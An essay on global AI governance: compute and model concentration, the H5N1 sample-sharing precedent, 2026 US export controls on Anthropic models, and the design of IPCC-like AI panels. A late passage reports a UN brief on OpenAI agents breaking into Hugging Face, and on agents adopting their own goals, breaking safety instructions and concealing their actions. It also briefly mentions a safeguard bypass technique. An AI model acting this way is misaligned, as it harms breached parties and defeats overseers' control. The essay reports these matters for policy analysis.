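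McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, points out that even when a country's own firms build data centres, these may still rely on NVIDIA's chips, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. A country can also be harmed by AI even if it has no developers or data centres and few users. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

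The panel's figures for 2025 show how unevenly models and computing power are spread:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models. Many notable models are not frontier models, so the 13 from elsewhere do not imply 13 more frontier developers. The panel attributes almost all leading general-purpose models to American and Chinese companies. The computing figures are based on where the machines are, regardless of who controls them, so an American company's cluster in the Gulf would count toward the 10%. The figures also omit clusters that their owners have kept secret.

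Some of the equipment that frontier models depend on comes from places that host no frontier developer. At several steps in the supply chain, one company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips.

### Climate models and vaccines

Climate science and medicine also depend on a few countries. For the sixth round of CMIP, the project in which climate modellers share results, 49 groups registered about 100 models, and few of those groups were in Africa or Latin America. A WHO review in 2022 found that ten manufacturers supplied about 70% of the world's vaccine doses, excluding Covid-19 vaccines. Influenza vaccine production used to be even more concentrated. In the mid-2000s, the WHO estimated that about 90% of production capacity was in Europe and North America, in countries with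 about a tenth of the world's people.

AI has fewer host countries than climate science or global health, but having few hosts does not in itself prevent outsiders from checking the evidence. Suppose every frontier developer were based in one country that required them to publish their weights, training records and safety tests. A laboratory in Lusaka could run any test it liked, and nobody could take back the copies it had downloaded, but it would have no say in what the developers built next. Now suppose that fifty countries each had a developer and that every developer kept everything secret. Each government could regulate a company, but the laboratory would know no more than before unless Zambia were one of the fifty, in which case it might learn about one model.

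Having more host countries would also help outsiders, because a country that one government had cut off could turn to a developer somewhere else. The number of hosts therefore affects bargaining and dependence, while who can check a claim depends on openness.

### What outsiders had to offer elsewhere

In climate talks, many poorer countries bargain mainly with their own emissions. Rich countries can't stabilise the climate if emissions in India, Indonesia and Brazil keep rising, so they have had to offer those governments money and technology in return for cooperation.

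Countries with tiny emissions can bargain with their consent, because the UN climate talks decide by consensus and a determined group can hold up an agreement. In 2015 small island states and their allies got the aim of limiting warming to 1.5 °C into the Paris Agreement, alongside the weaker limit of 2 °C that larger countries preferred. The same conference invited the IPCC to write its 2018 report on 1.5 °C, so a group of countries with little money and few climate modellers changed what the world's experts assessed.

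In health, poorer countries have patients whom drug companies need for trials, often because a disease is rare in rich countries. This gives them only limited leverage, because sponsors can sometimes run trials elsewhere. India tightened its rules on clinical trials in 2013, after a court case about deaths and poor consent procedures. Approvals of new trials fell sharply, some sponsors went to other countries, and India later relaxed some of the rules. Virus samples have proved harder to replace than trial patients.

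### Indonesia and the H5N1 samples

Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent influenza viruses to a network that the WHO coordinates. A few large laboratories, which in 2007 were in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, compared the samples, picked strains suitable for vaccines and passed them to manufacturers free of charge. This arrangement suited countries that could afford the vaccines.

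H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, began infecting people in Indonesia in 2005. By early 2007 it had killed more than 60 people there, more than in any other country. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, then learned that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from a virus that had killed an Indonesian. Nobody had asked Indonesia for permission, although WHO guidance from 2005 said that WHO laboratories would do so before passing a virus on. Rich countries had begun to place advance orders for pandemic vaccines, so if H5N1 had started to spread easily between people, Indonesians would probably have had to wait for a vaccine.

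Indonesia stopped sending virus samples abroad around the start of 2007. It cited the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises countries' rights over their own genetic resources. In February it signed a preliminary agreement with Baxter, an American vaccine maker, to exchange samples for help with making vaccines. Critics rightly said this endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists abroad could no longer track how the virus was changing in the country with the most deaths. But the critics were mostly defending an arrangement under which Indonesia supplied the virus and had no claim on vaccines made from it.

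In March the government said it would resume sharing if the terms changed, and in May it sent a few samples. That month the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, ordered negotiations. The negotiations took four years, during which Indonesia shared viruses only occasionally.

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 came during the talks and largely confirmed Supari's complaint. Rich countries had contracts for most of the vaccine. The WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, many of them after the worst was over.

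The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Its main terms are an exchange:

- Countries promptly send the WHO's network samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic.
- Manufacturers that use the network together pay the WHO about $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run when the framework began.
- A vaccine maker that receives a virus signs a contract with the WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate a share of its vaccine during a pandemic (normally at least 10%), reserve a similar share at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

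The WHO has since signed contracts with more than a dozen vaccine makers, which should give it over 400 million doses in an influenza pandemic. The yearly payments have helped developing countries improve their laboratories and surveillance. The contracts have not been tested, however, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The framework also leaves out seasonal influenza and every other disease, so it gave nobody a claim to Covid-19 vaccines.

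It has another weakness that matters for AI. A company has to sign only when it receives a physical virus, and it can now build one from a genetic sequence instead. In 2013 scientists at Novartis and partner institutes made candidate vaccine viruses against H7N9, another bird flu, from sequences that China had posted online, without waiting for a sample. Once a country has published a sequence, anyone can copy it, even if the country refuses to send a sample.

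### The pathogen-sharing annex

Governments have been trying to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. The WHO's member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its system for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex. Under the agreement's main text, participating companies should make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. Member states have to settle in the annex who must promise this, when and in return for what.

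Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival proposals from the July round, by the Africa Group and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories under the WHO, recognised databases for genetic sequences, and binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, how sequences fit into the system, and when a user's obligations begin. More than 80 countries, many of them African, had proposed draft contracts in December 2025. They want standard contracts inside the annex, while others want it to set only minimum requirements and let the WHO negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

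The dispute continued in the autumn. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*, reports a warning by the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, that polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the agreement. Developing countries nevertheless opened the September round by insisting on binding contracts (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026), and the round ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegates thought positions were converging, but they had not even agreed whether the definition of a dangerous pathogen should exclude influenza.

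After another round in November, the governments reaffirmed that they would finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The WHO will elect a new leader that month, and Patnaik expects the election to affect the talks (*Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, 2026). As of December 2026 there is still no annex, almost twenty years after Indonesia stopped sending samples.

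### What non-host countries could withhold

Indonesia's refusal worked because manufacturers needed current viruses and could not get Indonesia's elsewhere. The ministry was able to stop the supply and could bear the consequences, and the WHO could turn one country's complaint into terms for everyone. An AI asset gives a country leverage only to the extent that it meets similar conditions.

| Asset | Do frontier developers need it? | Could a country withhold it effectively? |
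|---|---|---|
| Market | Yes, for revenue | A large one could |
| Data and languages | To some extent | Rarely, since copies are already online |
| Workers who label data | Less than they did | No, the work moves elsewhere |
| Minerals | Yes, through chips and power equipment | Only a dominant supplier could |
| Data-centre sites | Yes | Weakly before construction, better afterwards |
| Chip-making equipment | Yes | Yes, at great cost |
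| Votes | Not at present | Easily, but to little effect |

Developing countries have started to ask for an exchange of this kind. Writing for the South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up, Danish (2026) says in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* that these countries supply data, users and labour to the AI economy but capture little of the value. Danish wants the UN AI Panel to study how countries might share the benefits, including access to frontier models. The complaint resembles Supari's, but what these countries supply may be valuable without being scarce enough to bargain with.

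Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) make the most optimistic case for non-host countries, though it predates the current generation of models. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, they challenge the assumption that countries in the global South can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They argue that decisions in countries such as India and Singapore would matter if developers trained dangerous models on supercomputers or in cloud data centres there, if developers kept relying on people there to rate models' answers for a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or if someone there adapted a powerful open-weight model into a dangerous one. They also argue that developing countries might help to shape international rules for AI, as they have in climate talks and disputes over drug patents.

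These countries could be important for the reasons given, but that doesn't mean they have something to bargain with. For example, a government that fails to notice a dangerous training run in a local data centre affects the whole world, but that failure doesn't give it access to OpenAI's test results.

Human feedback looks like the weakest bargaining asset. In 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a company with workers in Kenya, to label violent and abusive text so that models could learn to avoid it. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark. They still pay people, often specialists, for judgements, but if workers in one country walked out, most of the work would move to another.

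Countries cannot withhold data that is already on the public internet. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded its community's speech to build its own language tools and refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. OpenAI nevertheless listed 1,381 hours of Māori from the web in the training data for its speech model, Whisper. New, private data such as hospital records are easier to withhold. Local knowledge may be more valuable for testing than for training, since someone in Kenya who knows how mobile-money scams work can write tests that a developer in California would not think of. A developer that wants to sell in Kenya has some reason to pay for those tests.

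Minerals can give a dominant supplier leverage. China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 hurt manufacturers in several countries and helped bring the United States to a trade truce. But China has frontier developers of its own, and it controls most of the refining as well as much of the mining. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but an embargo would hurt battery makers long before it slowed a frontier developer.

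ASML's machines are much closer to the influenza samples, because nobody else makes them. Threatening to withhold them would be dangerous for the Netherlands, though. ASML would lose sales, and the US government could stop shipments of the light sources for its most advanced machines, which come from ASML's factory in San Diego. European governments have so far offered cooperation instead of threatening to withhold it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in late June 2026 the European Union and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement to secure minerals and AI supply chains, while the United States was restricting their access to frontier models.

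Data-centre sites are scarcer than they used to be. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that Europe could gain leverage by hosting computing power. It notes that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from a competitor, xAI, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had enough of its own. Before construction starts, however, a company can make several countries compete for the site. Once the data centre is built, the company can't move the buildings or the power supply, so the government can ask for more. That favours countries that write conditions, such as testing time for public evaluators, into the original permit. McNeil's point about dependence still applies, because a government that shut the site down would have the chips but no model to run on them.

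A country can use access to its market to influence foreign developers, as Italy has shown. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. When the same authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italy then blocked the service. OpenAI changed its product because it wanted the European market and could expect other regulators to follow Italy, while DeepSeek evidently thought it had less to lose.

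Countries without frontier developers have many votes, but those votes currently give them little bargaining power. In the drug patent disputes that Abungu and colleagues use as a precedent, rich countries wanted to start a new round of trade talks in 2001 and needed developing countries' consent. The developing countries obtained a declaration protecting their right to override patents for public health. There is currently no AI treaty that the United States or China badly wants and that other countries could block.

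Countries that host frontier developers may one day need other countries to act within their own borders, much as they do with emissions cuts. If criminals in many countries can run dangerous open-weight models, the United States will want those countries to arrest them, secure their data centres and report attacks. Policing misuse requires money and training, so poorer countries could reasonably ask for both, along with early warning of what new models can do. Host countries have an interest in agreeing. Asking for this help is a better tactic than threatening to tolerate criminals, who would also attack people in the country that tolerated them.

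### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for selected organisations. On 12 June the company received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

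The government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the security concern. S&P Global (2026) later reported that an official told Congress other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to.

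According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the lawyers were surprised because the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also held in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and companies had relied on those opinions. An American customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

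On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic could release the model to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. According to Axios, the department can withdraw access again whenever it thinks this appropriate.

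The United States was already moving toward routine early access. An executive order on 2 June had called for a "voluntary" framework for reviewing frontier models, though Just Security notes that the order created no power to require a licence. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary only in name. That is hard to dispute after June, because a company that has seen the government switch off its main product is unlikely to refuse a request for early access.

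For AI risk assessment, the directive's wording matters as much as its length. Britain's AI safety institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Read literally, the directive would have barred the institute's foreign staff from testing the model again, even to check whether the reported bypass was serious. It could also have barred up to 38 of the 40 members of the UN AI Panel, whose report lists only two members under the United States. Most of the world's independent experts would then have been unable to check the government's judgment that the model was too dangerous for foreigners.

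### Who abroad gets restricted models

Anthropic had restricted access to its models before the government did. In April 2026 it offered Mythos Preview, an earlier model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations, most of them American, through Project Glasswing. In mid-April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that the company planned to give British banks access. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* reported that Japan's three largest banks would be the programme's first Japanese members.

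CPO Magazine reports that on 2 June Anthropic said it would add 150 organisations in about 15 countries to its programme, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. AI Frontiers dates the EU's access to about two months after that of the first American organisations. Yet Axios reports that on 1 July a European Commission spokesperson still hoped to gain access through further talks, and said the EU had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI in the meantime.

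These arrangements let banks and security agencies repair their software, and allies gained access in roughly the order of their ties to the United States and to Anthropic. The arrangements were not designed for assessing the model's risks, and a bank's security team has no duty to tell anyone what it learns. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help shape such controls instead of having them imposed. The Emirates have money and large data centres to offer, so they are much more likely to get an answer than Malawi would be if it made the same request.

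Many governments would rather build their own AI than depend on foreign developers. Brookings counts 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 projects to do so. Few of these projects will produce a frontier developer. AI Frontiers notes that Meta will invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models are a cheaper way to guard against losing access, because the developer can't revoke a copy that someone has downloaded. They also let a university in Nairobi run every test that needs the weights, but its results would apply to the model it tested, and perhaps not to a closed model that is several months ahead.

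### American withdrawal from climate bodies

Climate assessment depends on the United States as well. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept its officials away from an IPCC meeting and ended a contract that paid for some of the panel's support staff. In January 2026 it announced that the country would leave the IPCC, the UN climate convention and dozens of other organisations. The United States had been the IPCC's largest donor over the years, and American agencies maintain about half of the roughly 4,000 floats that measure ocean temperature worldwide.

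The IPCC has carried on. American universities and scientific societies formed an alliance to nominate authors when the government did not, and Americans are still among the authors of the seventh assessment. Modelling groups in Europe, Japan and China still run the shared experiments. Other countries would need years and a lot of money to replace the floats, so a long American absence would make some findings less certain. But the past measurements are already public, so the US government can't withdraw them.

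An AI panel would have a harder time, since it has no equivalent of the other 40 or so climate modelling groups. If the United States barred foreigners from testing American models, the panel could test Chinese ones, but it would learn little about Anthropic's safeguards from studying DeepSeek's. Climate science depends on the United States mostly for money and equipment, which others can supply, while an AI panel would need its permission to test American models.

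### A bargain over access for AI

A bargain like the influenza framework would have to offer developers something they want, which for now is mainly customers. Member governments could agree on a standard contract for any company that sells frontier models to them. The company would give approved evaluators specified access before release and at fixed intervals, let them share their findings with every member, and pay a fee toward the testing. A single contract would stop a company from playing small countries off against each other. Under the influenza framework, manufacturers similarly sign with the WHO rather than with individual countries such as Indonesia.

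The European Union is the obvious place to start because it has a large, rich market and its AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to models on sale there. Britain has the most experienced testers outside the United States, but Anthropic's refusal to submit a model in September shows that skill alone doesn't guarantee access. AI Frontiers suggests that European countries work with Britain, India, South Korea, Japan and Canada on evaluations, incident monitoring and shared purchasing standards. Purchasing is a practical first step because a government can set terms for what it buys without passing a law that binds everyone else. A buyer can also ask for information about the whole company, including models used only internally, which product rules tend to miss.

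An African coalition would have less purchasing power than Europe, but more than its members have separately. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a non-binding African Union strategy from 2024 that covers 55 countries. About 13 of those countries had their own strategies or draft policies by July 2025. If African countries joined a European contract as full members, they would receive the test results, and the fee could pay for tests in Swahili or Hausa. If Europe bargained alone, its regulators would be better informed, but people in African countries would notice no difference.

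Companies could respond by withholding their models from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Developers that spend heavily and have impatient investors may find it harder to give up a market of 450 million people for long, but they could delay releasing their best models there, and European businesses would complain. The US government might also treat the contract as a trade barrier. The Commission's spokesperson told Axios that the EU's legislation was not up for negotiation, but a serious threat of tariffs would test that position.

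A contract with a company also does not bind its government. Vaccine agreements have the same flaw. In 2009 Australia made the manufacturer CSL supply Australians before exporting swine flu vaccine to the United States, and in 2021 India held back exports by the Serum Institute, the main supplier of Covid-19 vaccine to poorer countries. An American export order would likewise override Anthropic's promises to a coalition. Members could limit the damage by getting the test results before a model went on sale, because they would keep those results whatever the government ordered later.

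The bargain is therefore more promising as a way to get evidence than as a guarantee of continued use. A country whose hospitals or power grid depend on a model should keep an open-weight substitute ready, even one that performs less well.

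## International assessment panels with balanced membership

Even if outside experts gained full access to a frontier model, other governments would need a reason to believe what they reported. In climate science, the IPCC deals with this by having experts from many countries assess the evidence together. Canada and France proposed an "IPCC for AI" in 2018, but it turned into a looser forum, the Global Partnership on AI. Today, the UN AI Panel and the group behind the International AI Safety Report partly resemble an IPCC for AI.

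### The argument for an IPCC for AI

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), published shortly before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, is the best-known version of the proposal. It called for an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running another AI company, Inflection, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a fuller outline the same month with more signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

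Suleyman and Schmidt thought politicians were arguing about regulation without knowing what they would be regulating. Their panel would regularly tell governments which models existed, what the models could do, who was deploying them and where the technology might be in three years. It would do no research of its own and make no policy proposals, which they thought would keep it cheap and impartial. They expected companies to hold some information back but hoped that a trusted body would create an expectation of openness, though companies still mostly choose what to share.

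They also wanted computer scientists and researchers to run the panel, instead of political appointees or diplomats. This departs from the IPCC more than the name suggests, because governments decide what the IPCC assesses, elect its officers and approve its summaries line by line.

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Governments act together more readily when they share an account of the facts.
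2. They are more likely to trust an account that experts from many countries have written.
3. Enough published evidence exists for such experts to assess.
4. A panel with balanced membership would therefore help governments act together on AI.

Climate history gives some support to the claim about acting together. The IPCC's 1990 report became the basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, which governments adopted two years later. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, treat the convention as a measure of the IPCC's success, though they allow that the IPCC may not have been the main driver. The UN AI Panel, however, presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting with no power to regulate or enforce anything. Even if governments accepted the panel's report in full, they would have no treaty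 negotiations in which to use it.

The claim about trust goes back to Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman. When developing countries disagreed over the first report, Bolin said that many of them did not trust assessments in which "their scientists and policymakers" had not taken part. Suleyman and Schmidt's panel would have included scientists but not policymakers.

### The state of the evidence

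In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered a "Commission on Frontier AI" modelled on the IPCC and similar bodies, but doubted that it would have enough research to review, given the relative lack of work on the risks of advanced AI. For comparison, they noted that a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, figures that cover only one of its three main volumes. The group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN AI Panel.

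A thin literature also makes a panel more vulnerable to political pressure. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, those experts would have no robust discipline to help them resist it. Ho and colleagues concluded that a commission aiming for broad political representation might fail to build a scientific consensus, and that less formal advisory panels might cope better with the pace of change.

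NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025 (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). Yet there is still very little public evidence about something as basic as what people use general-purpose models for.

Researchers also have no agreed way to use evidence about a model to estimate the likelihood of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It reports that specialists disagree about which current methods are best, although the code of practice for the EU's AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" ones.

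One approach to risk assessment starts from a scenario, such as criminals using a model to attack company networks. Analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They base the initial figures on past attacks, then ask experts how much a model with certain test scores would change each number. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $40 million.

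The numbers being multiplied are guesses, and most current risk models treat them as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified. If each of the four numbers is typically off by a factor of three, independent errors will partly cancel, and the answer will typically be off by a factor of about nine. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the experts overrated the AI model in every estimate, the answer will be off by a factor of 81. Jackson and colleagues also consider Bayesian networks, which represent the causes as a diagram in which the probability of each step can depend on earlier ones. A Bayesian network handles dependence between steps better, but it can require far more estimates.

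Nuclear engineers faced an easier version of the problem. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident from the probabilities of the equipment failures and human errors that could lead to one. Engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things.

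Workshop participants had reservations about every kind of data they might use. Test results can indicate that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it for harm. Incident reports often omit what AI contributed. Experts need at least one of these kinds of data to make an informed estimate. As more attackers use AI, it also becomes harder to establish a baseline for how well they would do without it.

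The IPCC calls an outcome "likely" only if it puts the probability at 66% or more. For temperature, its scientists can base that estimate on physics and test their models against more than a century of measurements. An AI panel could adopt the same terms, but its members would have no agreed way to estimate the probabilities.

The premise that enough evidence exists therefore holds for only some subjects. A panel can assess how models perform on tests, whom deepfakes harm and where the computing power is, but it can't yet say with much authority how likely an AI catastrophe is. This gap in evidence is another difference from climate science, along with private employment, closed models, rapid change and the small number of host countries. A panel could help to narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues suggest holding workshops, publishing research agendas and writing a conceptual framework that gives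 separate groups a common language, as IPBES did for biodiversity.

### The two panels that governments set up

The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes how the UN chose the members. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people based on expertise, discipline, region and gender, and also considered governments' nominations. The General Assembly appointed all 40 to three-year terms in February 2026.

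By nationality, 15 members come from Western Europe, North America and the other countries that the UN groups with them. Ten come from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Africans make up a fifth of the members, whereas only 2 of the 211 risk experts who gave a region in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study were in Africa. But nationality is a poor guide to where people work. The members listed under Senegal, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis are all at American universities.

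The August consensus broke down when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote, because members serve in a personal capacity.

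Neither governments nor UN officials approve the panel's findings. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, which probably made the resolution easier for military powers to accept. Scientists without security clearance would have had little information about classified programmes anyway. But the boundary is awkward, because a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. The panel can assess this ability but not its military use, which is one of the most important.

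The International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject, the risks of general-purpose AI. Its interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. By Bommasani's count, 96 experts worked on the 2025 edition, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio, as chair, has full editorial control. Pouget and colleagues point out that the British government set these procedures on its own and that the countries involved in the interim report were mostly rich. Advisers can publish a dissent. Ireland's did so in 2024, objecting that the report's general tone was "excessively negative".

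More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. About 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States had backed the previous edition but declined to back this one.

| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Risks of general-purpose AI |
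| Role of governments | Set the outline, nominate authors, comment, approve the summary | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers, who comment |
| Last word on the summary | Governments, line by line | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The chair |
| Time per full report | Five to seven years | One year | One year |

### What government approval adds and costs

Governments disagreed about their own role when they negotiated the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that these countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. By his account, this was much less than the line-by-line approval governments have at the IPCC. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final resolution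 was vague and left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the panel's rules.

Developing countries had good reason to want a link. A country without an AI laboratory may have no candidate for a 40-seat panel, but every government has officials who can point out what a report has missed. A panel of independent scientists is also closer to richer countries, because its members come from a research community concentrated there.

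Hughes and colleagues describe how governments benefit from taking part in the IPCC. Officials who comment on a draft have to read it, consult other departments and work out what it means for their country. This matters most for governments that cannot afford their own scientific assessment. Taking part also gives officials some ownership of the result, and a government can hardly dismiss a sentence it has approved as a foreign opinion. Since the Paris Agreement, IPCC reports have also been a formal input to the review of progress on climate change held every five years.

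These benefits are unevenly spread. The IPCC has 195 member governments, of which about 120 attend its plenary meetings and about 40 take an active part. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active. Approval sessions can overrun, and delegates who depend on the IPCC's fund for their travel may have to leave before the end, so a poor country can miss the final debate over text it has a formal right to approve.

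Approval also slows a panel down and makes it less frank. On 21 September 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, and announced the findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty about one as a sign that the systems would stay controllable.

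Under the IPCC's rules, government delegates would have had to agree on each of those sentences, including delegates from the United States, where OpenAI is based. They seem unlikely to have done so within about two months, or to have left the wording as blunt. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and no government has committed to accepting this brief's findings.

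Approval by consensus would probably work worse for AI than for climate, because few countries host frontier developers. If an oil producer weakens a sentence in an IPCC summary, readers can still read the underlying chapter and the studies it cites. The US government could object to a sentence about an American model and, as it showed in June 2026, also stop foreigners from using the model to check it.

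Some of the IPCC specialists whom Hughes and colleagues consulted thought it would be enough for governments to approve the outline and comment on drafts, with the authors deciding the final text. The UN panel sets its own working methods, so it could invite comments from governments and publish them with its replies. This would give developing countries a formal way to influence the report without giving any country a veto.

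### The proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues had expected this conflict. Their 2024 paper, which came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concluded that no single body could be fast, technically deep and widely accepted. They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would work with its member states, as the IPCC does, to produce one over several years on a broad range of AI issues. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI only. Possible hosts for this second report were the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. The UN could formally request the annual report as an input to its own.

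They advised against a purely scientific panel under the UN because it might dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The General Assembly nonetheless created a panel close to this model. In spring 2025, the draft resolution already called for an annual report, so the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adapted its advice. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended working groups that would report every six months and supply material for the annual report.

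As a result, independent experts write both existing international reports every year, and nobody produces the slower report that governments would have negotiated and approved.

The UN panel has not diluted its treatment of AI risk so far. It devoted its first brief to loss of control, and some critics think it pays too much attention to such dangers. The warning about legitimacy has held up better, given the American vote. But a month before that vote, the United States announced that it would leave the IPCC, where it had a say over every line. A share in the drafting would therefore probably not have won its support.

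Pouget and colleagues also wanted the two reports to be coordinated but distinct. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report published in February 2026 and became co-chair of the UN panel a month later. His role in both makes coordination easy, but agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them.

Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best available summary of the evidence, but argues that experts still need to agree on what it means. He wants NeurIPS to organise that effort because it brings together more AI researchers than any other conference. He concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, but thinks its conflict-of-interest rules could manage the problem. A gathering of AI researchers would also have too few of the lawyers, doctors and economists who understand many of the risks best.

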